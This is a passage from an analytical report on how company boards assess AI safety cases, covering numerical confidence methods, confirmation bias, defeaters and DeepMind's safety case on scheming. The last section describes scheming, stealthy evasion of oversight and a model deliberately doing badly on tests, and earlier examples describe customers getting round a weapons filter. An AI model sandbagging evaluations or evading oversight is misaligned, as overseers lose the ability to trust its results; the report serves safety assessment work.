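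Boards most need help spotting flaws, and the experiments provide almost no evidence on that. Each risk assessment counted as correct and complete in the answer keys, so a participant who noticed a missing threat would have earned no marks for it and might have lost some by writing it down. Participants were also given specific questions, whereas a director has to decide what to ask about a document. Real safety cases are also much longer than anything a student can work through in 40 minutes.

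Asking directors which format they prefer is a poor substitute for testing how well they understand each one. Labunets and colleagues summarise an experiment by Sharafi and colleagues in which participants preferred diagrams to text, although they were equally accurate with both and took considerably longer with the diagrams. Broccia and colleagues tested students in person and found no significant relationship between their overall scores and how easy or useful they found the notation, which had a median rating of 4.6 out of 5 for ease of use. In the smaller online group, higher scores were linked to higher ratings for ease of use, so it isn't settled whether such ratings reflect understanding.

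## Methods that put a number on confidence

A safety case could also come with a number for how far to trust it. A director with twenty minutes to read Model M's case may want to know whether its top claim is 60% or 99% likely to be true, whatever format the argument is in. The top claim usually just states that the system poses no unacceptable risk, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that this leaves readers asking how confident they should be in it. A number could also help a developer decide when it has done enough safety work, or compare two arguments for the same claim.

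Words can be a poor substitute for numbers. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) cites the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, when people understood "fair chance" in different ways. But numbers can mislead too. The paper also cites the Challenger space shuttle, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather.

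The number measures confidence in the argument, which is different from the chance of an accident. Barrett and colleagues compare it to the confidence of a weather forecaster who has been wrong one time in 20 and can therefore be 95% confident when predicting sun. If a board is 95% confident in Model M's case, there is a 5% chance that the top claim is not adequately supported. Even if it isn't, the model might do no harm. Some top claims also contain a probability, such as at most a 1% chance of losses above $1 billion, and the board then has to distinguish that probability from its confidence in the argument.

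### Combining the values

In most methods, experts start at the bottom of the diagram and give each item of evidence a value between 0 and 1 for how well it supports its claim. A formula then combines the values step by step up to the top. The result depends on how well calibrated the experts are, and there is often no data to check this. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they used a panel of language models, which makes the values easier to reproduce but not necessarily right.

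Suppose reviewers hold each of Model M's three sub-claims (about hacking, weapons requests and theft) at 0.95. The top claim needs all three. If they are independent, so that learning whether one is true tells the reviewers nothing about the others, the values multiply:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857.

Independence is doubtful here, since one hurried team may have commissioned all three reports. If nobody knows how the claims depend on each other, the reviewers can only give a range. Imagine 100 equally likely ways the world might be, with each claim false in 5 of them. If all three claims fail in the same 5, the top claim keeps its support in the other 95. If they never fail together, something is wrong in 15 and the top claim keeps its support in only 85. The answer therefore lies between 0.85 and 0.95. For any set of necessary claims with confidence *cᵢ*,

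1 − Σ(1 − *cᵢ*) ≤ confidence ≤ smallest *cᵢ*,

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative. Mathematicians call these limits Fréchet bounds.

| Necessary claims | Confidence in each | Lowest | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.857 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.818 | 0.99 |

When the doubts are small, assuming the claims are independent gives nearly the lowest possible figure for confidence in the top claim, so a board told 0.857 has not been badly misled even if the claims are related. The number of claims matters more. Twenty claims that each seem almost certain support the top claim less well than three that seem slightly less certain.

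Barrett and colleagues had this problem with a small piece of an AI safety case, which argued that a developer would detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Each of the seven elements that needed values had to reach about 99.3% for the whole piece to reach 95%. With invented values between 60% and 90%, multiplying gave 17% and the lower bound was zero. They think 99.3% would be extremely hard to justify for any of these elements, and a full safety case has many more.

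### A claim nobody wrote down

Each additional claim lowers the confidence figure, so an author can raise it by leaving out a necessary claim. The case for Model M assumes that the developer has identified every serious route to harm, and a calculation that covers only the case's three sub-claims treats that assumption as certain.

Suppose a sceptical reviewer gives the assumption a confidence of 0.6. If all four claims are independent, confidence in the top claim falls from 0.857 to 0.514. If their dependence is unknown, it lies between 0.45 and 0.60, and no improvement to the three reports can raise it above 0.60. A director who sees only 0.857 can't tell that a claim is missing. A more sophisticated formula would not help, because it can't include a claim that nobody wrote down. The calculation also leaves out the unstated belief that 50 hacking tasks resemble real break-ins, unless the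 expert considered it when rating that report at 0.95.

### Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer methods

Most of the more elaborate methods belong to two families. The first, Bayesian methods, use a network of linked statements, with probabilities for how each depends on the others, and update the probabilities as evidence comes in. They can represent dependence that simple multiplication ignores. In an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers test a program by comparing its output with an answer key. The engineers derived both from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can make both wrong together. A faulty program passes 33% of the time, based on probabilities that Bloomfield and Rushby admit they invented. This falls to 13% if the engineers first make sure that the specification is easy to test against.

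Confidence in a program that has passed rises only from 99.5% to 99.8%, because the example starts from a strong belief in the program. The example's inputs imply 98.5% confidence before anyone runs a test, so the original tests added only about one percentage point. A board shown "99.5% after testing" would probably credit the tests with much more than that, so it should also ask for the starting figure.

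Dempster-Shafer methods separate evidence against a claim from a mere lack of evidence. For each report, a reviewer divides a total of 1 between "supports the claim", "counts against it" and "undecided". Take one report at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and another at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The standard rule first discards the share in which the reports contradict each other:

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19.

It then adds up the share in which both support the claim, or one does and the other is undecided:

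0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66.

Dividing 0.66 by 0.81, which is what remains after the contradictions are removed, gives about 0.815. The two middling reports together give more support than either did alone. This is reasonable if they are independent, but two reports that share a flawed starting point would wrongly strengthen each other. Researchers have since proposed many other combination rules.

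Both families need a lot of human input. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates the work for an argument with about 350 elements. A Bayesian method could require up to 971 decisions and a Dempster-Shafer method up to 1,716. If software filled in the routine decisions, the work would take about 14 and 26 hours respectively. These estimates allow an average of five minutes to assign a value to an item of evidence, which seems optimistic for a report on a month-long attempt to steal an AI model. Researchers are still proposing new methods. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes one based on belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and illustrates it with a simple example.

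### Graydon and Holloway's test

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods for NASA. Five were Bayesian, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. Inventors already customarily illustrated a new method with one example, usually a small argument for which the method produced a plausible number. Graydon and Holloway objected that one plausible result can't show that a method is reliable, whereas one absurd result is a reason to doubt it.

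The researchers first tried to reproduce each method's published example. Then they altered the example in a way that would change any sensible person's confidence, and checked whether the number changed too. They kept the inventors' own weights and formulas wherever they could, to avoid being accused of misusing the method. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. This does not show that the other three are sound, because two had no worked example that the researchers could reproduce and the third's example was not suited to alteration.

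One of the nine was a Dempster-Shafer method by Ayoub and colleagues. The original example was an argument that a system was safe because engineers had dealt with each of its two hazards. Graydon and Holloway increased the number of hazards to 21 and gave 20 of them the same good evidence, a mathematical proof that the hazard could not occur. Under the method, support for the top claim was 0.801. They then supposed that someone had made the proof for one hazard worthless by typing the wrong premises into the proof software, so they cut its support from 0.8 to 0.05. Support for the top claim fell only to 0.765, which was still acceptable under the method.

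The method averages the hazards with equal weights, so a loss of 0.75 on one of them lowers the total by 0.75 / 21, or about 0.036. The result was 0.777 in another version, where all the proofs were sound but operating records showed the remaining hazard occurring far more often than permitted.

Graydon and Holloway also merged 19 of the hazards into one without changing the system or the evidence, and report that support fell from 0.765 to 0.079. The second figure looks like a mistake, because it is the sum of the three remaining values divided by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555. They thought the result clearly failed the method's loose test for acceptance, but the corrected result does not. Their main point still holds, because a drop of 0.21 is far too large for a change in how the hazards are listed.

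Zhao and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method. In their example, 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete led to 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway raised the 85% to 99.9%, and the result rose only to 90.0%. When they lowered it to 0.1%, meaning the reviewer was almost sure the list was incomplete, the result was still 86.4%. The claim that the list was complete hardly affected the result, so including it in the calculation left much the same danger as omitting it.

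The cause was a table of probabilities in the original example, which Zhao and colleagues had called "very arbitrary". The table gave the premises at least an 80% chance of being adequate even when the list was incomplete, so no amount of doubt about the list could bring the final answer below 72%. Different numbers would have given a more sensible result, and Graydon and Holloway do not blame the probability theory. But a board would see the 86.4% without seeing the table used to calculate it.

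Another method, by Cyra and Górski, was too pessimistic. It multiplies values in arguments over hazards, and it turned high confidence or better in the handling of each of 20 hazards into "very low confidence" in the system. A method by Nair and colleagues used a questionnaire that included a question about whether there was information on the competence of the staff, which an assessor could confidently answer yes even if the information showed a long record of incompetence.

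Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods needed much more validation before anyone used them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They suggested checking whether different people get similar numbers for the same argument, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents. They also noted that few of the inventors had explained how to turn a number into a decision. Without that explanation, a director who hears "80%" does not know whether it is high enough.

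### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby answered in December 2025 with a new method for Assurance 2.0, their approach to building and assessing safety cases. They had previously proposed multiplying the values or adding up the doubts, as in the Model M calculation. They no longer recommend either for general use, because the result for a large argument is always very low and depends little on what the argument is.

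In the new method, reviewers must judge the argument logically sound and deal with the defeaters before any calculation begins. They then choose a formula for each step based on how its sub-claims support the claim above. The main formulas give very different answers for Model M's three sub-claims at 0.95.

| How the sub-claims relate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.85 |
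| All must hold, and each value already takes the earlier claims as true | Multiply the values | 0.857 |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk, here with equal weights | Weighted average | 0.95 |
| Each is an independent check on the same thing | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.9999 |

The method in the last row suits a claim that engineers have checked in two unrelated ways, for example by testing a program and by analysing its code. For Model M, it would wrongly treat three sub-claims that must all be true as three layers of protection, and so understate a one-in-seven doubt as about one in 8,000.

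The choice between multiplying and averaging is less obvious. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend averaging for arguments that go through separate hazards, as Model M's does. An average is correct if only one part of the risk can apply at a time, as with a car that drives either by day or by night. But Model M will face hackers, weapons-seekers and thieves all at once, and a failure against any of them would undermine the top claim. Multiplying seems better here, and a developer that averaged would report 0.95 instead of 0.857.

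Bloomfield and Rushby deal well with the incomplete list of hazards. They treat completeness as a condition on the whole step and multiply by the confidence that the list is complete. With 90% confidence that engineers have eliminated the listed hazards, the result is 76.5% if confidence in completeness is 85%, and 0.09% if it is 0.1%. (They misquote the 0.1% as 0.01%, which doesn't affect the argument.) They add that a reviewer would have rejected such a case as unsound before reaching the calculation.

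They rely entirely on that earlier check to answer the example of the worthless proof. They concede that their formulas, like most others, are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many, but they expect reviewers to notice that the claim is unsupported and stop. This fairly describes good practice, but it means that the board depends on the reviewers, rather than the number, to catch the bad proof. Reviewers who missed the problem would probably also give the proof a high value. People who sign a case without reading it, as at the Nimrod handover, could supply reassuring values for every hazard.

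They call the regrouped hazards contrived, since an argument usually divides naturally into parts and evidence from a smaller test deserves less confidence. Their own weights are a better answer. If two hazards carry equal risk and reviewers assign them confidences of 0.95 and 0.50, the weighted average is 0.725. Splitting the first hazard into ten leaves that average unchanged if each piece gets a tenth of the hazard's weight, though someone still has to set the weights.

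People therefore have to use their judgement to choose the values for the evidence, the formula for each step, the weights and the confidence in any conditions, and to decide whether the argument is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby also let assessors adjust a result by a factor they choose. Most of these judgements are unavoidable, and writing them down at least lets other people dispute them. The method seems most useful for comparisons, such as which doubt is most worth reducing, because a consistent bias in the inputs matters less when comparing two results. Its inventors mainly recommend it for such comparisons and for deciding how much effort a less critical system deserves. An earlier report, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022), argued that confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement", although a busy director would like to reduce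 it to one.

### What readers make of the number

The inventors of five of the twelve methods suggested that theirs would communicate a safety argument better than the alternatives. Graydon and Holloway found only two empirical studies of any of the methods, and neither tested communication. In one, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge short arguments and compared their answers with the method's results. The two typically differed by about one step on a verbal scale, roughly as much as a student's first and second answers to the same question. Cyra and Górski had also used the students' answers to tune the method, so some agreement was to be expected. In the other study, 21 safety experts gave their opinions of a method after watching a presentation about it. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments of evidence more accurate, and the other eight were neutral.

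Bloomfield and Rushby tested their method on Graydon and Holloway's examples but did not test it with readers. They hope its simplicity will reassure practitioners, many of whom distrust numerical estimates of confidence. Simple arithmetic should make a result easier to check, but a director could follow every multiplication and still not ask what the calculation left out.

A less ambitious measure might be safer. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to report how many of the known defeaters have been resolved, for instance 17 out of 20. This count is not a probability and does not reflect how thorough the search for defeaters was, but it does prompt readers to ask about the three that remain unresolved.

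Barrett and colleagues propose showing executives a chart that rates the evidence, the argument and the degree of scientific agreement alongside the numerical confidence. They also advise stating risks negatively, because patients are more willing to take a drug when told that 90% of people have no side effects than when told that 10% do. If boards react the same way, "86% confidence" and "a one-in-seven chance that the argument fails" could lead to different votes on Model M. Barrett and colleagues want randomised trials of such displays, run by people who did not design the displays, but report no trial of their own.

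## Confirmation bias and the search for counterarguments

A confidence calculation leaves out any hazard that the people who wrote the safety case never looked for. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, thinks their task makes them especially likely to miss hazards. An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for signs that it is safe and will usually find some. Confirmation bias is this tendency to seek and favour support for what one already believes.

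### Leveson's objection and Wilkinson's reply

Leveson took up the subject while advising the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster, when many people were suggesting that safety cases would solve America's problems. She read everything she could find about safety cases, then argued against making them the basis of US regulation in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011).

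In the lecture slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people can always find an argument and some evidence that a system is safe, whether or not it is. If their goal is to prove safety, they will concentrate on the evidence that supports it. She concludes that regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument for its safety. A team defending Model M's weapons filter, for example, might keep collecting requests that the filter blocked. Another thousand blocked requests would feel like progress, but one transcript of a customer getting around the filter would be more informative.

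Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, says that outside reviewers of a safety case suffer from the same confirmation bias as the people who wrote it. She also doubts that regulators could be expert in every kind of argument a company might send them, and says she could not do the job well herself. She describes a European regulator who accepted companies' risk calculations because their systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer.

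Peter Wilkinson, a safety consultant who had regulated North Sea platforms for the British government, replied to Leveson's 2011 paper while advising the US Chemical Safety Board on its Deepwater Horizon investigation. In his reply, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, which the Board hosts on its website, he agrees that confirmation bias is a real problem. He says this is why Britain and Australia rely so heavily on a regulator to rigorously challenge each offshore safety case, and that Leveson pays too little attention to the regulator's role.

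They may both be right, but about different countries. By Leveson's figures, Norway had about 100 highly trained people overseeing 105 offshore installations, and Britain had roughly one inspector per rig. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. A regulator with Norway's staffing could plausibly challenge every case, but with American staffing it could hardly read them all.

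Leveson prefers rules that tell companies which procedures to follow, and said in the same discussion that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias because the company does not choose what to show the regulator. Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway in Asia, disagreed. He said that developers give regulators evidence under any system of regulation, and that they can be selective about the facts. A company can also hold a required review and produce polished paperwork without learning much about the product.

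### Evidence about safety cases in particular

Neither side has much evidence on whether writing a safety case makes people miss hazards. Leveson says that most of the published cases she has seen are incorrect, but she does not say in the slides how many she read or how she judged them. The 45 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues found in three published cases partly support her claim. But these fallacies need not come from bias, since an author can also make mistakes that weaken the case for safety.

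She also says the Nimrod investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. That overstates its findings, since Haddon-Cave blamed careless use of safety cases and wanted the military to keep them. But in his 2017 speech he lists "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of military safety cases, which is close to the bias she describes. People assumed the Nimrod was safe before the safety case was written, so a different kind of document might not have changed anyone's mind.

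The 2011 paper also claimed that accident rates were much higher in some industries that had adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil. Wilkinson replies that Leveson gave no source and that North Sea data do not support the claim. But the data he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after Britain introduced safety cases offshore, so they can't show how accident rates changed after the introduction. Leveson herself wrote in 2014 that linking countries' accident rates to their style of regulation is "dicey at best". The same caution weakens her argument from civil aviation, which has an excellent safety record and relies on detailed rules.

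Wilkinson's best evidence is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's safety case regulations improved the identification of hazards. For some companies, preparing a safety case was the first time they had thought about their operations in such a structured way. So preparing a case can make people look for hazards. But because these companies had done little structured analysis before, the review doesn't show that they found more hazards than they would have by searching for dangers without having to argue for safety.

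The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. In another thread on the mailing list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an engineer describes writing a safety case for an emergency door release on a passenger train. An official inquiry had recommended the device after an accident, and he expected to show that it made the train safer. The evidence showed that it increased the risk, so he could not make the claim. Another contributor saw no systematic bias in the assessors he knew who worked with safety cases. These accounts show that people can overcome the bias, but they are little evidence of how often, because engineers cannot report the hazards they never noticed.

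Even supporters of safety cases take the criticism seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some objections to safety cases as resting on false premises, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the problems Leveson identifies are similar to those Haddon-Cave identified.

One way to test the claim would be to give two groups of engineers the same design, with several hazards planted in it. One group would write an argument that the design is safe, the other would look for ways it could hurt someone, and the experimenter would count the hazards each group found. Leveson and Wilkinson agree that there have been few rigorous studies of safety cases. Leveson reports that her own method of hazard analysis, which starts from the ways a system could become unsafe, found so many routes to an accidental launch in a missile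 defence system that deployment and testing stopped for six months. That is impressive if accurate, but she compares the method with older kinds of hazard analysis, not with safety cases.

### Arguing against one's own case

Chris Hobbs, a safety engineer at the software company BlackBerry QNX, shares Leveson's diagnosis but wants to keep safety cases. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), he says that someone using GSN sets out to find an argument that the system is safe, which can be a dangerous attitude. He cites "some evidence" from his own earlier experiment that the notation leads to confirmation bias. He proposes eliminative argumentation, in which engineers record every doubt they can think of, called defeaters, and then try to eliminate each one. Engineers using this method look for support for the conclusion that the system is unsafe, rather than the conclusion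 that it is safe.

Hobbs asks for doubts about the claim, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them. Take the claim that Model M's service blocks requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. The evidence is that outside testers sent 2,000 such requests and the service blocked 1,994. (The doubts and further numbers below are invented too.)

The developer's own report shows that the service let six requests through, which raises a doubt about the claim, called a rebutting doubt. The developer could read the six replies to see whether any would help someone build a weapon. Even if none would, the claim as written is false, and the author should change it to say what share of requests the service blocks.

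An undermining doubt is a doubt about the evidence. For example, the testers might have counted a request as blocked whenever the reply began with a refusal. If the developer rereads all the replies and finds 40 that first refused but then gave the help, the service let through 46 requests, or 2.3%, instead of 0.3%.

An undercutting doubt accepts the corrected count but questions whether it supports the claim. The testers sent each request once, while a real customer can reword a request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 2.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

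1 − 0.977ⁿ.

The chance is about 90% for 100 attempts. The developer might respond by suspending any account after three blocked requests, which would reduce the chance to about 7% per account. But a suspended customer could open another account, which raises a new doubt.

The developer has corrected a number, changed the service and narrowed the claim. A board that read only the original case would have seen 1,994 successes out of 2,000 and probably examined the case no further.

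### More than twenty missed problems

QNX wrote safety cases for its operating system in six different years between 2010 and 2016, and auditors accepted them all. Each time, the company also built a Bayesian network, one of the numerical methods, to convince its own safety engineers. For the 2018 certification it used eliminative argumentation instead, and Hobbs reports that this method uncovered more than twenty problems the company had missed. Engineers fixed some at once. For others that would take longer, the company sent its certification body 13 formal requests with plans for fixing them.

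One problem concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submit a change for review. In earlier years, the authors had asked whether programmers were following the rule. The programmers said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported this. In 2018 the authors asked whether anyone could think of a time when the rule had not been followed. Some programmers then said that colleagues did not always publish new results when they revised a change and resubmitted it. This had worried them for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

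The QNX example is a problem for Leveson's view that following a required process avoids confirmation bias. QNX had a required process, and both the programmers and the audit had confirmed that people were following it, but somebody still had to look for exceptions.

Another doubt concerned a document that tells customers about bugs that might affect safety, which QNX sometimes sent out late. There were also doubts about the tests that deliberately introduce errors into the software, because they turned out not to represent the random errors that happen in real use.

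These results are the most concrete evidence that looking for defeaters works, but they come from one company and one of its own engineers. No second team worked on the 2018 version in the old way for comparison, and some of the problems might have been new since 2016. Hobbs admits that ordinary audits could have found all the examples he gives, though they had not. The success might also have less to do with bias than he suggests, because the programmers already knew about the missing results and only needed someone to ask. If so, a manager could get some of the benefit by asking staff what worries them, without drawing a diagram.

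### A list of places to look

People who are asked to doubt their own work may not know where to begin. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters into seven categories. The researchers searched 20 years of literature for published safety arguments that included defeaters and added their own arguments about small drones, for a total of six arguments from ten papers. Two of the researchers independently labelled the defeaters and grouped them. In one drone argument, the claim is that the battery has enough charge to complete the flight, and the defeater is "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated."

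The same format works for Model M's filter:

| Category | Source of the doubt | The filter works, unless... |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | Faulty reasoning | the author has assumed that because nobody has reported a failure, there has not been one |
| Contextual | Faults, human error or conditions in real use | an employee turns off the filter for a large customer by mistake |
| Evidence validity | Poor data, measures or tests | the testers tried an earlier version of the filter |
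| Requirements | Missing, wrong or outdated requirements | the developer's list of dangerous chemicals is out of date |
| Structural | Weaknesses in the design | the filter crashes and there is no backup |
| Adversarial | Deliberate attack | customers split a request into harmless-looking parts |
| Uncertainty | Gaps in knowledge, randomness or surprises | there is a way around it that nobody has thought of |

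The categories describe where a doubt comes from, while Hobbs's types describe which part of the argument it attacks, so the two lists could work well together. According to Gohar and colleagues, logical fallacies mainly affect the reasoning, contextual and adversarial defeaters affect claims and evidence, and a bad requirement can affect all three. The logical category takes its types from the list by Greenwell and colleagues, so the other six categories mostly add problems with the system and its surroundings that a reviewer who checked only the logic would miss.

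A company director could use the table without knowing much about AI. Asking what happens if the filter crashes doesn't require knowing how the filter works, though judging the answer might. The last category is less useful, because someone can always object that there may be a problem nobody has thought of, and no evidence will fully answer that. This objection could prompt a developer to leave a margin for error or keep monitoring the service after release, but it shouldn't count as a specific objection to the case.

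Gohar and colleagues admit that the categories overlap and that people who follow a fixed list may overlook unfamiliar problems. They tried the taxonomy on their own safety case for a system that authorises drone flights, but left user testing for later work. It remains unclear whether people who use the taxonomy find more real problems than people who don't.

### What 19 practitioners said

In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber investigated whether people who work on real assurance cases use any of these techniques. They invited 29 people from their professional networks and interviewed 19 by video. The participants averaged 16 years' experience in assurance and came from fields such as car-making, aviation and defence. Two analysts separately labelled the topics in each transcript and then discussed their differences,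 after which their average agreement on the detailed labels rose from 57% to 97%.

Sixteen of the 19 interviewees had reviewed assurance cases and 14 had written them, but only five had approved any. The interviews are therefore much better evidence about authors and reviewers than about boards.

| What practitioners reported | Number out of 19 |
|---|---|
| **Ways of gaining confidence** | |
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
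| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Questioning each step of the argument | 5 |
| A numerical method on a real system | 2 |
| **Uses of the results** | |
| Communicating with interested parties | 14 |
| Understanding the remaining risk | 8 |
| Fixing problems | 8 |
| Supporting a decision to deploy | 6 |
| Avoiding confirmation bias | 5 |

All the participants used review, but one was uncomfortable with how much trust people place in it. Five participants questioned each step, and they usually contrasted this with less focused reviews that check spelling or notation but not whether the argument is sound.

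The participants who used defeaters generally found them valuable. One said that, after writing safety cases for several releases of a product, they tried defeaters and found "something like 25 problems that we had not seen previously", about a dozen of which were hard to fix. This closely resembles what Hobbs reported, and because the participants are anonymous, the two accounts cannot be treated as independent evidence.

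Defeaters may also be less common than the figure of 12 out of 19 suggests. Diemert has published work on eliminative argumentation, so people in his professional network may be more likely than most to use it. Participants reported the benefits themselves, and Diemert, Shortt and Weber did not inspect their safety cases to see whether they had improved.

Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of numerical confidence, and one had a positive one. Some feared that an unfounded number is worse than none, because people who know little about assurance cases may trust it and stop looking for other reasons to be confident. Others worried about what to tell a regulator who asked how they arrived at 86%. Two assessors could also choose quite different numbers, with no obvious way to decide which to trust. Ten participants said results were hard to interpret, for example because nobody could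 say whether 0.82 is enough to deploy a system.

Eleven of the 13 critics knew about numerical methods but had never used one on a real system. Of the two people who had, one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. The critics' opinions mostly don't come from experience, but they may be right, since two NASA researchers got implausible results from most of the methods they tested. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, propose a more limited use for such numbers, finding where in an argument more confidence would most improve confidence in the top claim, which doesn't require telling a board that the system is 86% safe.

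More than twice as many participants used the results to communicate as to support a deployment decision. Few of the participants had been in a position to approve anything, so this difference may not mean that decision-makers hear about confidence without acting on it. Six is also probably an undercount, because the interviewer asked an open question and recorded what people happened to mention. The figures do suggest that these results often reach people outside the safety team, so it is important to know how those people read them.

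### Large diagrams and flexible arguments

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) had touched on the same problems in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, for which they interviewed nine people, including two assessors from a US federal agency that certifies products. Seven valued the clear structure of assurance cases as an aid to communication. Four found the diagrams easy to understand, but participants rated navigating and understanding large cases as the most important challenge. Five recommended combining diagrams with text and tables.

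Some participants also thought assurance cases were too flexible, because manufacturers choose their own arguments and might leave out an aspect of safety through bias or self-interest. One federal assessor described an assurance case as a way to present a design to someone who knows nothing about it, "trying to convince them that it's safe and effective". The assessor meant this as praise, but it is close to what Leveson objects to.

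Cheng and colleagues asked generally about benefits and difficulties, while the 2024 interviews focused on how people gain confidence, so the larger number of people who mentioned defeaters in 2024 doesn't show that practice had changed. Both groups of participants were small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts.

### When to stop, and what to leave in

Participants in the 2024 interviews said it is hard to know when to stop looking for defeaters. Other kinds of safety analysis have stopping rules. An engineer checking how each part on a list could fail, for instance, can stop at the end of the list. But someone can always think of another doubt about Model M's filter. A developer might stop after three easy ones and report that it has resolved every known defeater. One partial solution is to have several people search separately and stop when a new person finds nothing important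 that the others missed. This would not help much if they all had the same training and blind spots.

A count of resolved defeaters is also easy to inflate. An author can often reword a claim such as "the service has a backup filter" as the defeater "unless the service has no backup filter" and immediately resolve it. Diemert, Shortt and Weber describe a disagreement about what resolving a defeater achieves. On one view, it only restores the confidence the argument had before anyone raised the doubt. On another, the case deserves more confidence because someone looked for a problem and dealt with it. The second view seems right if the search could realistically have found a serious fault, but it gives no reason to reward an author for inventing weak objections and resolving them.

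Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) recommend recording resolved defeaters in the finished case, along with how each was resolved, which helps reviewers and saves people from repeating the work. Some of the 2024 participants feared that readers who don't know the method would criticise a case unfairly because of the doubts still visible in it, even when these were marked as resolved.

Suppose a board compares Model M's case, which lists 30 resolved doubts, with a rival's case that lists none. An untrained director might think Model M is the riskier product, although the rival may never have looked for problems. If the developer deletes the doubts to avoid this, the director can no longer see that the original figure of 1,994 blocked requests was wrong, or why the service now suspends accounts. It would probably be better to keep the important doubts in a short table showing what prompted each one,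 what the developer found and what changed. Directors could then ask about the doubts that changed nothing, because the developer may have been too easily satisfied with those answers.

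## Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming and its outside reviews

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case on scheming, which is an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that the models they tested lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming. A team of outside reviewers later listed 20 defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail. DeepMind had already raised ten of them when it published the case.

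### An argument from inability

The top-level claim is that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had goals its developers did not want. This is an argument from inability, so a company making it doesn't have to show that its model has good intentions, which would be much harder.

DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, and that the model in question lacks at least one of these abilities. Stealth here means the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing, and situational awareness means the ability to discover and use relevant facts about where and how the model is running.

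DeepMind supports the claim that harm requires both abilities partly with published research and partly with a comparison to employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would have to be about as stealthy as those people to succeed. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the same argument to a later model and names sabotage of code, research and decisions as the three threats behind the argument.

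DeepMind relies on tests to support its claim that the model lacks the abilities needed for scheming. Five stealth tests give a model a goal to reach without raising suspicion, and DeepMind compared the results with those of a small number of people. Eleven awareness tests check whether a model can work out something about its own set-up and use it to complete a task.

It is easy to misunderstand how these claims combine. The top claim needs both branches to hold, but the branch about tests holds if the model lacks either ability. Suppose a director is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks awareness (invented figures). If the chances of being wrong on each are independent, the chance that the model lacks at least one ability is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. But a single cause, such as the model doing badly on purpose, could make both sets of tests misleading.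 If the two judgments are always wrong together, the chance is only 90%.

### How the outside team worked

Stephen Barrett led the outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each gave it about a day a week for three months. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, and Bloomfield took part in the review. (Barrett and colleagues later reused the DeepMind case in a trial of a method for assessing decision-makers' understanding.)

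Following Leveson's advice, the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. Each member first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then worked out what the case was meant to cover, drew its own picture of the system and made its own list of routes to severe harm. Two members each examined a branch of the argument, then criticised each other's findings. Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

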